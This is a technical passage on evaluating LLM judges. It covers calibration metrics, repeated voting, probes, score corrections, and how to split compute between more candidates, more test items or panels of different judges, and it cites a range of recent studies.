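Nie and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.68 for votes on whole proofs and 0.90 for votes on proposed errors, both using 15 votes on a set of research-level problems. The first measures how well the votes separate valid proofs from invalid ones, as labelled by humans, and the second how well they separate serious errors from minor or imaginary ones, as labelled by another model. The 0.22 difference therefore doesn't measure a gain in filtering proofs. If the model never proposes an error that a proof contains, neither figure falls, but the invalid proof can still be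 accepted.

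## Measuring the effect on calibration

As the ticket question showed, a judge can rank answers perfectly with scores that are wrong as probabilities. Calibration matters when someone uses the score itself to make a decision, for example by sending every verdict below 90% confidence to a human reviewer. With repeated judging, the share of calls that agree can serve as the confidence score. Making more calls reduces the noise in that share, but it still measures how consistent the judge is, not how often it is right.

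### Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A judge that states 80% confidence in an answer scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A judge that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

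Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

ECE and the Brier score can give different results. A forecast that gives each of the four ticket answers a 25% chance has an ECE of zero, because exactly one in four is right, even though it doesn't distinguish the answers at all. Its Brier score is 0.188. Reading the eight-call averages as probabilities gives a worse Brier score, 0.224, although those averages ranked the right answer first.

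The Brier score also covers how well the forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones. Meteorologists split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between bins, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) show why the distinction matters for repeated sampling. They compared three sources of confidence on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered, so their evidence comes from question answering rather than judging.

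| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| A probe of the model's internal state | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the expected calibration error (ECE) of the others but the best Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. The probe, which needs only one pass over the question, improved the Brier score about three quarters as much as ten samples did. Its ECE rose from 0.034 with ten bins to 0.050 with 15, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins.

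### Vote share with few calls

If a judge answers only "correct" or "incorrect", the share of calls that say "correct" can serve as the probability that the answer is right. The share of calls that agree with the majority verdict can serve as confidence in that verdict, but it is too high when there are few calls. It is always 100% after one call, and it averages 75% after three calls to a judge that flips a coin.

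Let p be the share of "correct" verdicts that an answer would get in the long run, and S the share in K independent calls. S averages p and has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. For an answer whose outcome is y, the expected squared error is therefore

(p − y)² + p(1 − p)/K

The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited calls, and the second is the error added by stopping at K calls. At p = 0.7 and K = 4, the second term is 0.21/4 = 0.0525. Weather forecasters face the same problem when they run a model several times and report the share of runs that predict rain. In *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts*, Ferro splits the expected Brier score the same way, into its value for an unlimited number of runs and a term for the limited number.

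If a judge has p = 0.7 on every item and 70% of the answers are right, its long-run vote share is perfectly calibrated.

| Calls | Expected Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.236 | 0.133 |
| 16 | 0.223 | 0.092 |
| Endless | 0.210 | 0 |

At K = 1, this judge is miscalibrated because it gives every item a confidence of either 0% or 100%, while 70% of the answers in both groups are right. At K = 4 there are five possible shares, most of them still far from 70%, and the judge scores worse than someone who always says 50%. An evaluator would find a 16-call judge twice as well calibrated as a four-call judge, even if both were the same model with the same prompt.

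The noise spreads the shares towards 0% and 100%, which looks like overconfidence. If a judge's long-run shares are too close to 50%, the noise can partly cancel that error, so ECE may rise as added votes reduce the noise.

For the Brier score, an evaluator can remove the effect by subtracting S(1 − S)/(K − 1), which equals p(1 − p)/K on average, from each item's squared error. The correction requires at least two calls. The tutorial *Brier Score* describes weather software that makes this "fair" correction by default. The corrected score estimates how the judge would do with unlimited calls, so it is suitable for comparing judges tested at different K. Someone who will use four calls in practice should use the uncorrected score, because their results will include the noise from four calls. ECE has no equally simple correction, but the evaluator can draw the same number of votes at random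 from each judge's record before computing it.

### A steady judge can be confidently wrong

Even with unlimited calls, the vote share only converges to p, which measures how often the judge accepts an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a judge might accept one wrong answer in 95% of calls, because it overlooks the same mistake nearly every time, and accept one right answer in only 60%.

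| Expected squared error | 1 call | 8 calls | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted 95% of the time | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| Right answer, accepted 60% of the time | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.549 | 0.531 |

More calls reduce the error on the right answer but barely change it on the wrong one. The average error remains more than twice that of always predicting 50%, and the judge is still much more confident in the wrong answer.

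Consistent but wrong answers can account for most of a model's errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several variants of finance questions and scored the consistency of their answers from 0 to 1. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Consistency still helped predict errors, since 34% of answers below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The models were answering questions, not judging, but repeating one prompt is a weaker test than varying it, so repeated judging with the same prompt could miss at least as large a share of errors.

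*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how strongly agreement among a model's samples correlated with the majority answer being right. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark but never exceeded 0.6. This fits Lail and Markham's finding that the variance of a judge's scores poorly predicted where extra calls would help.

### Asking for a probability

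The cheapest alternative to counting votes is to have the judge state a probability with its verdict, which adds only a few tokens to a single call. Older models mostly gave high round numbers, and small models can still do this. For example, in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher, and different ways of asking gave almost unrelated results.

Current large models are better calibrated, although the wording of the prompt affects how well. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. With an ordinary scoring guide, calibration error ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%, measured with bins that hold equal numbers of items. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue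 for both verdicts before deciding. The error fell for every model, to between 3.3% and 13.5%.

The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. On the newer models, it lowered calibration error by 3.6 points on its own, while arguing both sides did not lower it. Because the warning mostly lowers the numbers a judge gives, it would presumably worsen the calibration of a judge that was already too cautious. Together, the warning and arguing both sides lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points on older models and raised it by 0.7 points on newer ones.

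Token probabilities come from the same single call but can be much worse calibrated than stated probabilities. Landesberg tested both on 490 pairs of answers by sorting the probabilities into five bins and averaging the gaps between the mean probability in each bin and how often the favored answer won. Stated probabilities were off by 0.12 and token probabilities by 0.27. In the top bin, token probabilities averaged 98%, but the favored answer won only 61% of the time. For stated probabilities, the figures were 88% and 76%. Landesberg explains that token probabilities show the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer. They may still be useful for ranking.

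According to Hsiao, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens, down from 20 for GPT-4.1, and only in some configurations.

### Linear probes against ten votes

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is right. A linear probe is a very small model trained on another model's hidden state, the list of numbers that model computes at each layer for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

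The judge compares two answers once, writing out its reasoning as usual. The probe then reads the last token's hidden state from a layer near the middle of the network. Radharapu and colleagues trained the probe to minimize the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts that they knew to be right or wrong. They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the majority's share of ten votes at temperature 0.7, the best voting settings they found.

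The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged here over the six Llama and Qwen judges. The first two sets of pairs come from the same source as the probe's training data.

| | Calls | Correctness pairs | Human preference pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's share of votes | 10 | 0.165 | 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.082 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.134 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.040 |
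| Linear probe | 1 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.129 |

The probe had by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on three of the four sets and used about a tenth of the compute of ten votes. Stated confidence, which needs no training, also had a lower average ECE than ten votes on every set. However, the results varied widely between judges. On the human preference pairs, the prompted Qwen judge had an ECE of 0.065 with ten votes, 0.077 with the probe and 0.194 with stated confidence. The Llama judges were overconfident when they voted, with an ECE of up to 0.310.

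Radharapu and colleagues report that calibration was best at about ten runs for most models and that judges tended to become overconfident with more runs. The average share of votes that go to the majority cannot rise as votes are added, so growing overconfidence would mean that the majority's accuracy was falling faster than that share. This can happen when p, the probability that a single vote is correct, is below one half on many items.

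On RewardBench, the probe did worst of the three. The judges were right on 86% of the RewardBench pairs on average, but only 58% to 79% on the sets used to train the probe, and the probe's estimates were too low. Stated confidence was too high almost everywhere, but this did little harm on RewardBench because the test was easy. A probe therefore needs to be checked on labeled items from the task where it will be used.

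The probe's advantage is also almost entirely in calibration. Radharapu and colleagues measured how well each method separated right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench. The AUC, averaged over seven judges, was 0.62 for the probe, 0.60 for stated confidence, 0.61 for a measure of disagreement among samples and 0.53 for the judge's token probabilities. A reviewer who can check only the least certain tenth of the verdicts would gain little by using the probe instead of stated confidence.

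The tenfold saving is in the number of calls. The saving in money is smaller if the ten replies share one prompt, because together they then cost about 4.4 times as much as one reply at the GPT-5.4 prices used earlier, or 2.7 cents more per item. At an assumed $2 per label, 4,000 labels would cost $8,000 and pay for themselves only after about 300,000 judgments. The method also requires access to hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models unless the provider runs the probe.

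Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, extended the idea to best-of-N selection with a small network that reads the hidden states of all N candidates together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the network's Brier score with 64 candidates was about half that of a probe that read each candidate alone. The gains were consistent only with about 16 or more candidates. Scoring 16 candidates took the network 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that wrote out a comparison.

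### Fitting a correction to labeled items

Radharapu and colleagues used 4,000 labels for the probe but none for the vote share, so the labels may explain part of the probe's lead. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to correct the votes. An evaluator could group the labeled items by their number of "correct" votes, then replace each vote count with the share of answers in that group that were right. The fitted rule for three-way votes described earlier is a more elaborate version of this correction.

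Suppose half of the items have p = 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have p = 0.5 and are right half the time. With enough labels to estimate the correction exactly, the expected Brier scores are:

| Calls | Raw vote share | Corrected vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.189 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| Endless | 0.170 | 0.170 |

One corrected call does better than four uncorrected ones. Most of the apparent benefit of repetition here came from making the numbers less extreme, which we can do using labels, without any extra calls. The remaining improvement, from 0.202 to 0.170, comes from the additional votes, which help tell the two kinds of item apart.

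A correction of this kind usually doesn't change the ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 ways of converting a judge's scores to the scale human raters use, with four judges and five datasets. The paper's own method matches the two distributions, so if 20% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 20% of the human scores are 2 or lower, a 3 from the judge becomes a 2.

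Fourteen of the 17 correction methods significantly improved on the raw scores. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Many of the methods guarantee this because they never give a lower corrected score to the item with the higher raw score. The correlation also stayed the same for the other methods.

An order-preserving correction can fix a threshold or an average, but it doesn't help best-of-N selection. When the judge accepts the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 60% of the time, such a correction can't put the right one first. At best it gives both a 50% chance of being correct, which lowers the Brier score from 0.531 to 0.25. Subasic and colleagues also found that correction narrowed the error gap between small and large judges, so an evaluator who needs scores on the human scale should try a small judge corrected with labels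 before paying for repeated calls to a large one.

### Correcting a benchmark's overall score

Sometimes the evaluator needs only one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. The judge's error rates are then enough to correct the total, without showing which individual verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies a formula from medical screening. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the right answers and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, then

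true accuracy = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% with this judge. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge therefore overrates weak models, underrates strong ones and shrinks every difference between models to 60% of its true size.

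Averaging the acceptance rate over more calls does not change this error, because the expected acceptance rate is the same for any K. A majority vote can raise or lower the judge's error rates, so an evaluator who uses one needs to measure them again with the same K.

The error rates are estimated from labeled answers, so having the judge score more answers doesn't remove the uncertainty about them. According to the paper, a 95% interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labels when the judge accepts 30% of the answers. That case is unusually favorable because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. By the same variance formula, a model that is right half the time would need about 640 labels, split equally between right and wrong answers.

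The correction can also make a result worse. It divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is barely better than chance, so small errors are magnified. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points lower, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

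The problem was using the same error rates for both models. The divisor was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was much worse at telling right from wrong among Gemma's answers. A different method, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was the right direction but three times the true gap. Extra calls would not have revealed the difference in error rates, because measuring it requires labels for both models' answers.

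## Other uses of the same budget: more candidates, more test items or different judges

Repeated judging can be a poor use of money even when it beats every single-pass scorer at the same judging cost. The same budget could pay for more candidate answers when the goal is to find the best one, or for more responses or test questions when the goal is to compare systems. In either case, it could also pay for one verdict from each of several different judges instead of several verdicts from one judge.

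### What a larger pool of candidates costs

Suppose one judgment costs λ times as much as generating one answer. N answers with K judgments each then cost as much as

N(1 + λK)

unjudged answers. In the earlier example, generating four answers cost $0.10 and one judgment cost $0.008, so λ is 0.32. Judging each of the four eight times brings the total to the price of about 14 answers. The same money would pay for ten answers with one judgment each.

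If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of having at least one right answer is 34% with four candidates and 65% with ten. The larger pool is the better use of the budget if the single-call judge picks a right answer, when there is one, a little over half as often as the eight-call judge does. It may not, because its scores are noisier and it has more wrong answers to reject.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much current models could gain from selecting the best of several attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 13.0 points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds than with a single attempt. For Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the difference is 20.9 points. Only a perfect selector would achieve the full gain, and in the paper's own experiments with smaller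 models, real selectors fell further behind a perfect one as the number of attempts grew.

### Voting on the answers instead of judging them

When answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote can select one without further model calls. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a generative verifier beats majority voting with the same compute. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A copy of the model trained as a verifier then checked each solution up to 32 times. Each check could be twice as long as a solution (λ = 2).

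With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions. But a solution with 32 checks takes as much compute as 65 without any, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall. Even when the number of checks could vary, it needed 8 times the compute to match the vote.

| Model and questions | Compute needed to match the vote | Best reported gain over the vote | Compute used for that gain |
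|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The extra compute is "up to 8×" according to the paper's abstract, but two of these five settings exceed that. The verifier eventually does better than voting because voting stops improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier helps most on hard problems, where the right answer may appear only once or twice and lose the vote.

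The ratio also depends on how good the verifier is. Training the verifier cut the compute it needed by up to 16 times compared with prompting the same model, and the two largest models in the table came closest to the vote. All of these models are now old, so a current judge might need less than 4 times the compute. The smallest gains are also uncertain, because AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year and a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem.

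Singhi and colleagues find that once a budget is large enough for checking to be worthwhile, the best number of solutions grows as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grows as the budget to the power 0.39. A budget ten times larger should therefore go to about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

None of this helps when there are no matching answers to count. Twenty essays or twenty computer programs are all different, so there is no majority answer, and an evaluator has to judge them.

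### A small verifier combined with the vote

Montgomery and colleagues did the same accounting in the comparison described earlier between a small discriminative verifier and Heimdall, a large generative one. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 128 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, and they measured accuracy on random draws of 2 to 128 of these solutions. The small verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning that led to it.

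| For 32 solutions | Operations | Relative to generation | Seconds on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating them | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100% | 1,434 |
| One discriminative pass each | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% | 1.7 |
| One written check each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 155% | – |
| Two written checks each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 310% | 3,424 |

Two written checks take about 150 times as many operations as a discriminative pass, but over 2,000 times as many seconds.

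The small verifier works only in combination with the vote. In the better of two combined rules, called pessimistic verification, each distinct answer gets the score

average verifier score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solutions that reached that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.17 for one that appears nine times, so a lone answer needs a much higher rating to win.

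| Accuracy with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest verifier score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Using the verifier alone did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets. On AIME 2025, voting gained 14.7 points over a single solution, and adding the verifier gained another 2.5 for 2% more compute. That is a good gain for so little compute, but it is again less than one problem. The published margins of half a point cover only random variation in which solutions are drawn, and a different set of 30 problems could easily change the result by more.

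The two methods perform about equally near 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, where the combined method chooses among about 34 solutions and Heimdall, checking each solution twice, chooses among about nine. Below that budget, Heimdall does worse because it has too few candidates. The combined method led by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶ operations and by 6.1 at half that, where Heimdall has only two solutions to choose from.

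Measured in time, the crossover comes at 22.5 minutes per problem. The paper's headline advantage of 15.3 points was also measured in time, at a limit of 13.8 minutes. It is so large because Heimdall had only one candidate to choose from at that limit, while the competing method had time for 16. According to the published timings, generating one solution takes 273 seconds and checking it twice takes 552, which uses the full 13.8 minutes. With two more minutes, Heimdall could handle four candidates, because the processor generates several at once, and the competing method's lead fell to 2.8 points.

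### How far a small trained verifier generalizes

The verifier was trained only on mathematics, so the GPQA column shows the only test outside its field. It still added 2.1 points to the vote's score there. However, GPQA's graduate-level science questions also have short answers that a vote can count.

Other 2026 papers found that tiny verifiers can replace large ones on familiar tasks. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier that reads the internal states the generating model has already computed, so, like a linear probe, it is difficult to use with closed models. With the larger generators, it matched a 7-billion-parameter reward model on grade-school mathematics while using about a hundred-thousandth of the operations per candidate. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined the scores of many judges and reward models,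 then trained a 400-million-parameter scorer to imitate the combined score. The small scorer kept 98.7% of the combined score's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

Results on unfamiliar material are worse. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trained verifiers to check translations of ordinary reasoning into formal logic, then tested them on notations they had not seen. Two reward models that output a score directly had AUCs of about 0.76 on familiar material but 0.53 and 0.59 on one new set, ProverQA, which is close to guessing. The paper's generative verifier stayed at 0.96 on that set. On another new set, however, one of the reward models beat a simpler version of the generative verifier by 0.77 to 0.60. A small verifier takes little enough compute to try on almost any task, but an evaluator should check it against the plain vote on labeled questions from the actual task.

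### Judging only where it can change the answer

Both equal-compute studies check every candidate the same number of times. But if all four solutions to a question agree, no judge can change the outcome, and that part of the budget would be more useful on another question.

*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides this question by question. It generates two answers, has an 8-billion-parameter judge rate each, and stops if the answers agree and the judge approves. Otherwise it generates up to eight answers and passes the four most promising to a 14-billion-parameter judge. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. It gives compute in thousands of tokens, with each token multiplied by the size of the model in billions of parameters.

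| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.7% | 94 |
| Early stopping | 83.5% | 333 |
| CoBa, middle setting | 82.9% | 392 |
| CoBa, strongest setting | 85.1% | 630 |
| Vote over 8 answers | 84.5% | 768 |
| Vote weighted by self-evaluation | 85.2% | 1,237 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 85.1% | 1,533 |

Selective judging beat an eight-answer vote by 0.6 points with 18% less compute, so judging can be worthwhile at much smaller compute budgets than Singhi and colleagues found. But part of the saving has little to do with judging. A rule that stops early, after about three model calls on average, used less compute and was more accurate than CoBa's middle setting. A perfect selector would have reached 91.4% accuracy. The researchers replayed stored answers instead of running the methods live, and the self-evaluation method is their stand-in for published systems.

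The choice of judge matters even more. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each question four times and called a checker once, only if the answers differed. With a stronger model as the checker, accuracy rose above the four-answer vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When the small models checked their own answers with the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. The stronger checker did even better when it could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form.

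The check added 44%, 83% and 100% to the compute for the four answers, so an equal-budget comparison would be with a vote over roughly six to eight answers. If the checker is strong, the cheap answers may also be unnecessary. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends having the checker answer the question without seeing the candidates. If it does as well alone, paying for the candidates did not improve the result.

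Judging several candidates in one call is another way to save money. Buvanesh and colleagues had models score 128 of their own answers in random groups of four, which takes 32 calls per round instead of 128, and reshuffled the groups each round. On mathematics and puzzles, this was 2 to 7 points more accurate than the best rival method, or matched its accuracy for 17% to 41% less money. On programming problems, all the methods peaked at about the same accuracy. Extra rounds made the rankings steadier, but accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below that of a perfect selector. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error would come from pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong.

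### More responses or more questions

A benchmark is usually meant to measure a system's average quality, but both the system's responses and the judge's scores vary from run to run. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. They put 120 questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to three chatbots on three separate occasions and graded each set of responses three times.

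| System | Accuracy | Standard deviation between response sets | Standard deviation between gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

The responses varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the gradings. If the GPT-5.5 figures are accurate, grading one set of responses nine times would leave a standard deviation of 0.45 points in the final score, while grading nine sets of responses once each would reduce it to 0.16.

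Collecting another 120 responses probably also adds little to the cost here, because each grading already involves 5,414 separate claims and three judge models, or 16,242 verdicts. This design also keeps grading noise low, since each score averages thousands of majority votes. A benchmark with one judge and one score per response would have more grading noise. The standard deviations are rough because there are only three response sets per system, and the true values could plausibly be half as large or several times larger.

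More responses still cover only the same 120 questions. *CyclicJudge* gives a formula for the whole trade-off. With n questions, m responses to each and K judgments of each response, the random error in a system's average score has the variance

question variance / n + response variance / (nm) + residual variance / (nmK)

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions with scores from 1 to 10, the paper's estimates for GPT-5.2 are 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for responses and 0.564 for the residual. One judgment of one response to each question gives a typical error of 0.13 points. Here is what five times as many judge calls would do:

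| Use of 400 judge calls | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, 1 response, 5 judgments | 0.0103 | 0.10 points |
| 80 questions, 5 responses, 1 judgment | 0.0095 | 0.10 points |
| 400 questions, 1 response, 1 judgment | 0.0032 | 0.06 points |

New questions help most because they reduce all three terms. The first row overstates the benefit of repetition, since the residual includes a judge's consistent biases on particular questions, which more calls to that judge do not average out. The advantage of new questions is smaller when two systems answer the same questions, because some of the variation between questions cancels when their scores are compared. It also shrinks when questions are expensive, as in the Office benchmark, where experts had to write and review the claims.

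No option in the table corrects a judge that is too generous or too harsh towards the system. For GPT-5.2, the five judges in the study differed from their average by about 0.58 points, which is several times as large as any of the errors above.

### When more verdicts do not reach the human ranking

This kind of bias can put systems in the wrong order, and adding test items does not correct it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had five judges compare responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that already had a human vote. They used each judge's verdicts to rank nine systems and compared these rankings with the one from human votes.

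| Judge | Pairs of systems in the human order (of 36) | Pairs where more verdicts did not help (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 16 |

The first column follows from the published rank correlations, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.89; a random order would average zero. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8 and found 0.67. The last column extends the earlier counts for Haiku, Opus and Luna to all five judges. The extra verdicts came from different battles, so the evaluator would have bought new test items and still got the wrong order.

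Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results. The human votes also record what users preferred, and the larger Claude models may have put more weight on correctness than those users did. Even so, for predicting user preferences, choosing the right judge helped more here than any number of extra verdicts from the wrong one. A small set of human labels would show which judge to use.

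### Ten judges, about three and a half votes

If no one knows which judge is right, using several seems safer than running one repeatedly, since different models should make different mistakes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored emotional-support conversations and found about 15 times as much variation between judges (1.439) as between two runs of the same judge (0.095). Part of that difference may be that some judges are stricter than others, which doesn't change the ranking.

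The mistakes overlap, however. If K judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the average error as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges on 1,133 pairs of answers, which gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. At that correlation, even an endless panel would be worth only 4.9 independent judges. Their ten judges were really five open-weight models with two prompts each, but the correlation was no higher between two prompts for the same kind of judgment than across prompt styles.

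Stronger judges had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

| Panel, on 400 RewardBench pairs | Average judge | Majority vote | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 60.3% | 3.75 |
| Three frontier judges | 92% | 93.3% | 1.41 |
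| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 91.5% | 3.83 |

Independence is therefore a poor basis for choosing a panel. The three frontier judges were the least independent but the most accurate, because each made few errors. Hossain and colleagues counted the ten-judge panel's tied votes, 13% of the total, as errors, which understates its accuracy. Giving ties half credit would raise it to about 67%. Using three frontier judges instead of one raised accuracy by about one percentage point and took three times as many calls.

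*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even stronger overlap among nine models from seven families, which judged how two sentences relate. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five of them were enough to reach 90% of that figure. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

On the three datasets, the majority vote of nine judges scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. But the average judge scored 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by an average of 4.5 points. In Han and Kim's results, the majority vote of five judges was also closer to the human ranking than the typical judge was, but further from it than the best two. A panel is useful for someone who has no labels, because it reduces the risk of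 relying on a poor judge. With enough labels to identify the best judge, that judge alone is usually as good and costs a fraction as much.

Weighting judges by accuracy helps if their accuracy differs enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 judges and reward models whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, and weights fitted to labels improved on a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Kohli's nine judges were about equally good, and weighting recovered little of the loss from their shared errors.

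### A mixed panel against repeats of one judge

*CyclicJudge* compares the two at an equal number of calls. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and also served as the judges. The paper tested how often the top-ranked model with five judge calls per question differed from the top-ranked model according to the full panel's average.

| Use of five calls per question | Different system in first place |
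|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each response | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one response | 27.2% |
| Each judge scores one of five responses | 20.0% |

The last method, a rotation, uses no more calls than a single judge throughout, and it combines the benefits of new responses and different judges. However, the comparison favors panels by design because the reference is the panel's own average. A judge whose scores differed from those of the other four would count as wrong even if people agreed with it. On a second benchmark, of mental health support, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of trials, while none of the three mixed methods changed it in any trial.

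At the same token prices, a panel of judges also costs more than an equal number of replies from one judge, because those replies can share a prompt, while each panel member needs the prompt sent separately. At the GPT-5.4 prices used earlier, eight shared-prompt replies cost $0.029, which would pay for only three or four separate judges.

The judge with a bias variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1 shows what this does to the comparison. Suppose other judges are equally good and share half of that bias variance, while the other half is particular to each. More judges average out the particular half along with the noise:

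| Judging method | Cost | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, eight replies to a shared prompt | $0.029 | 0.63 |
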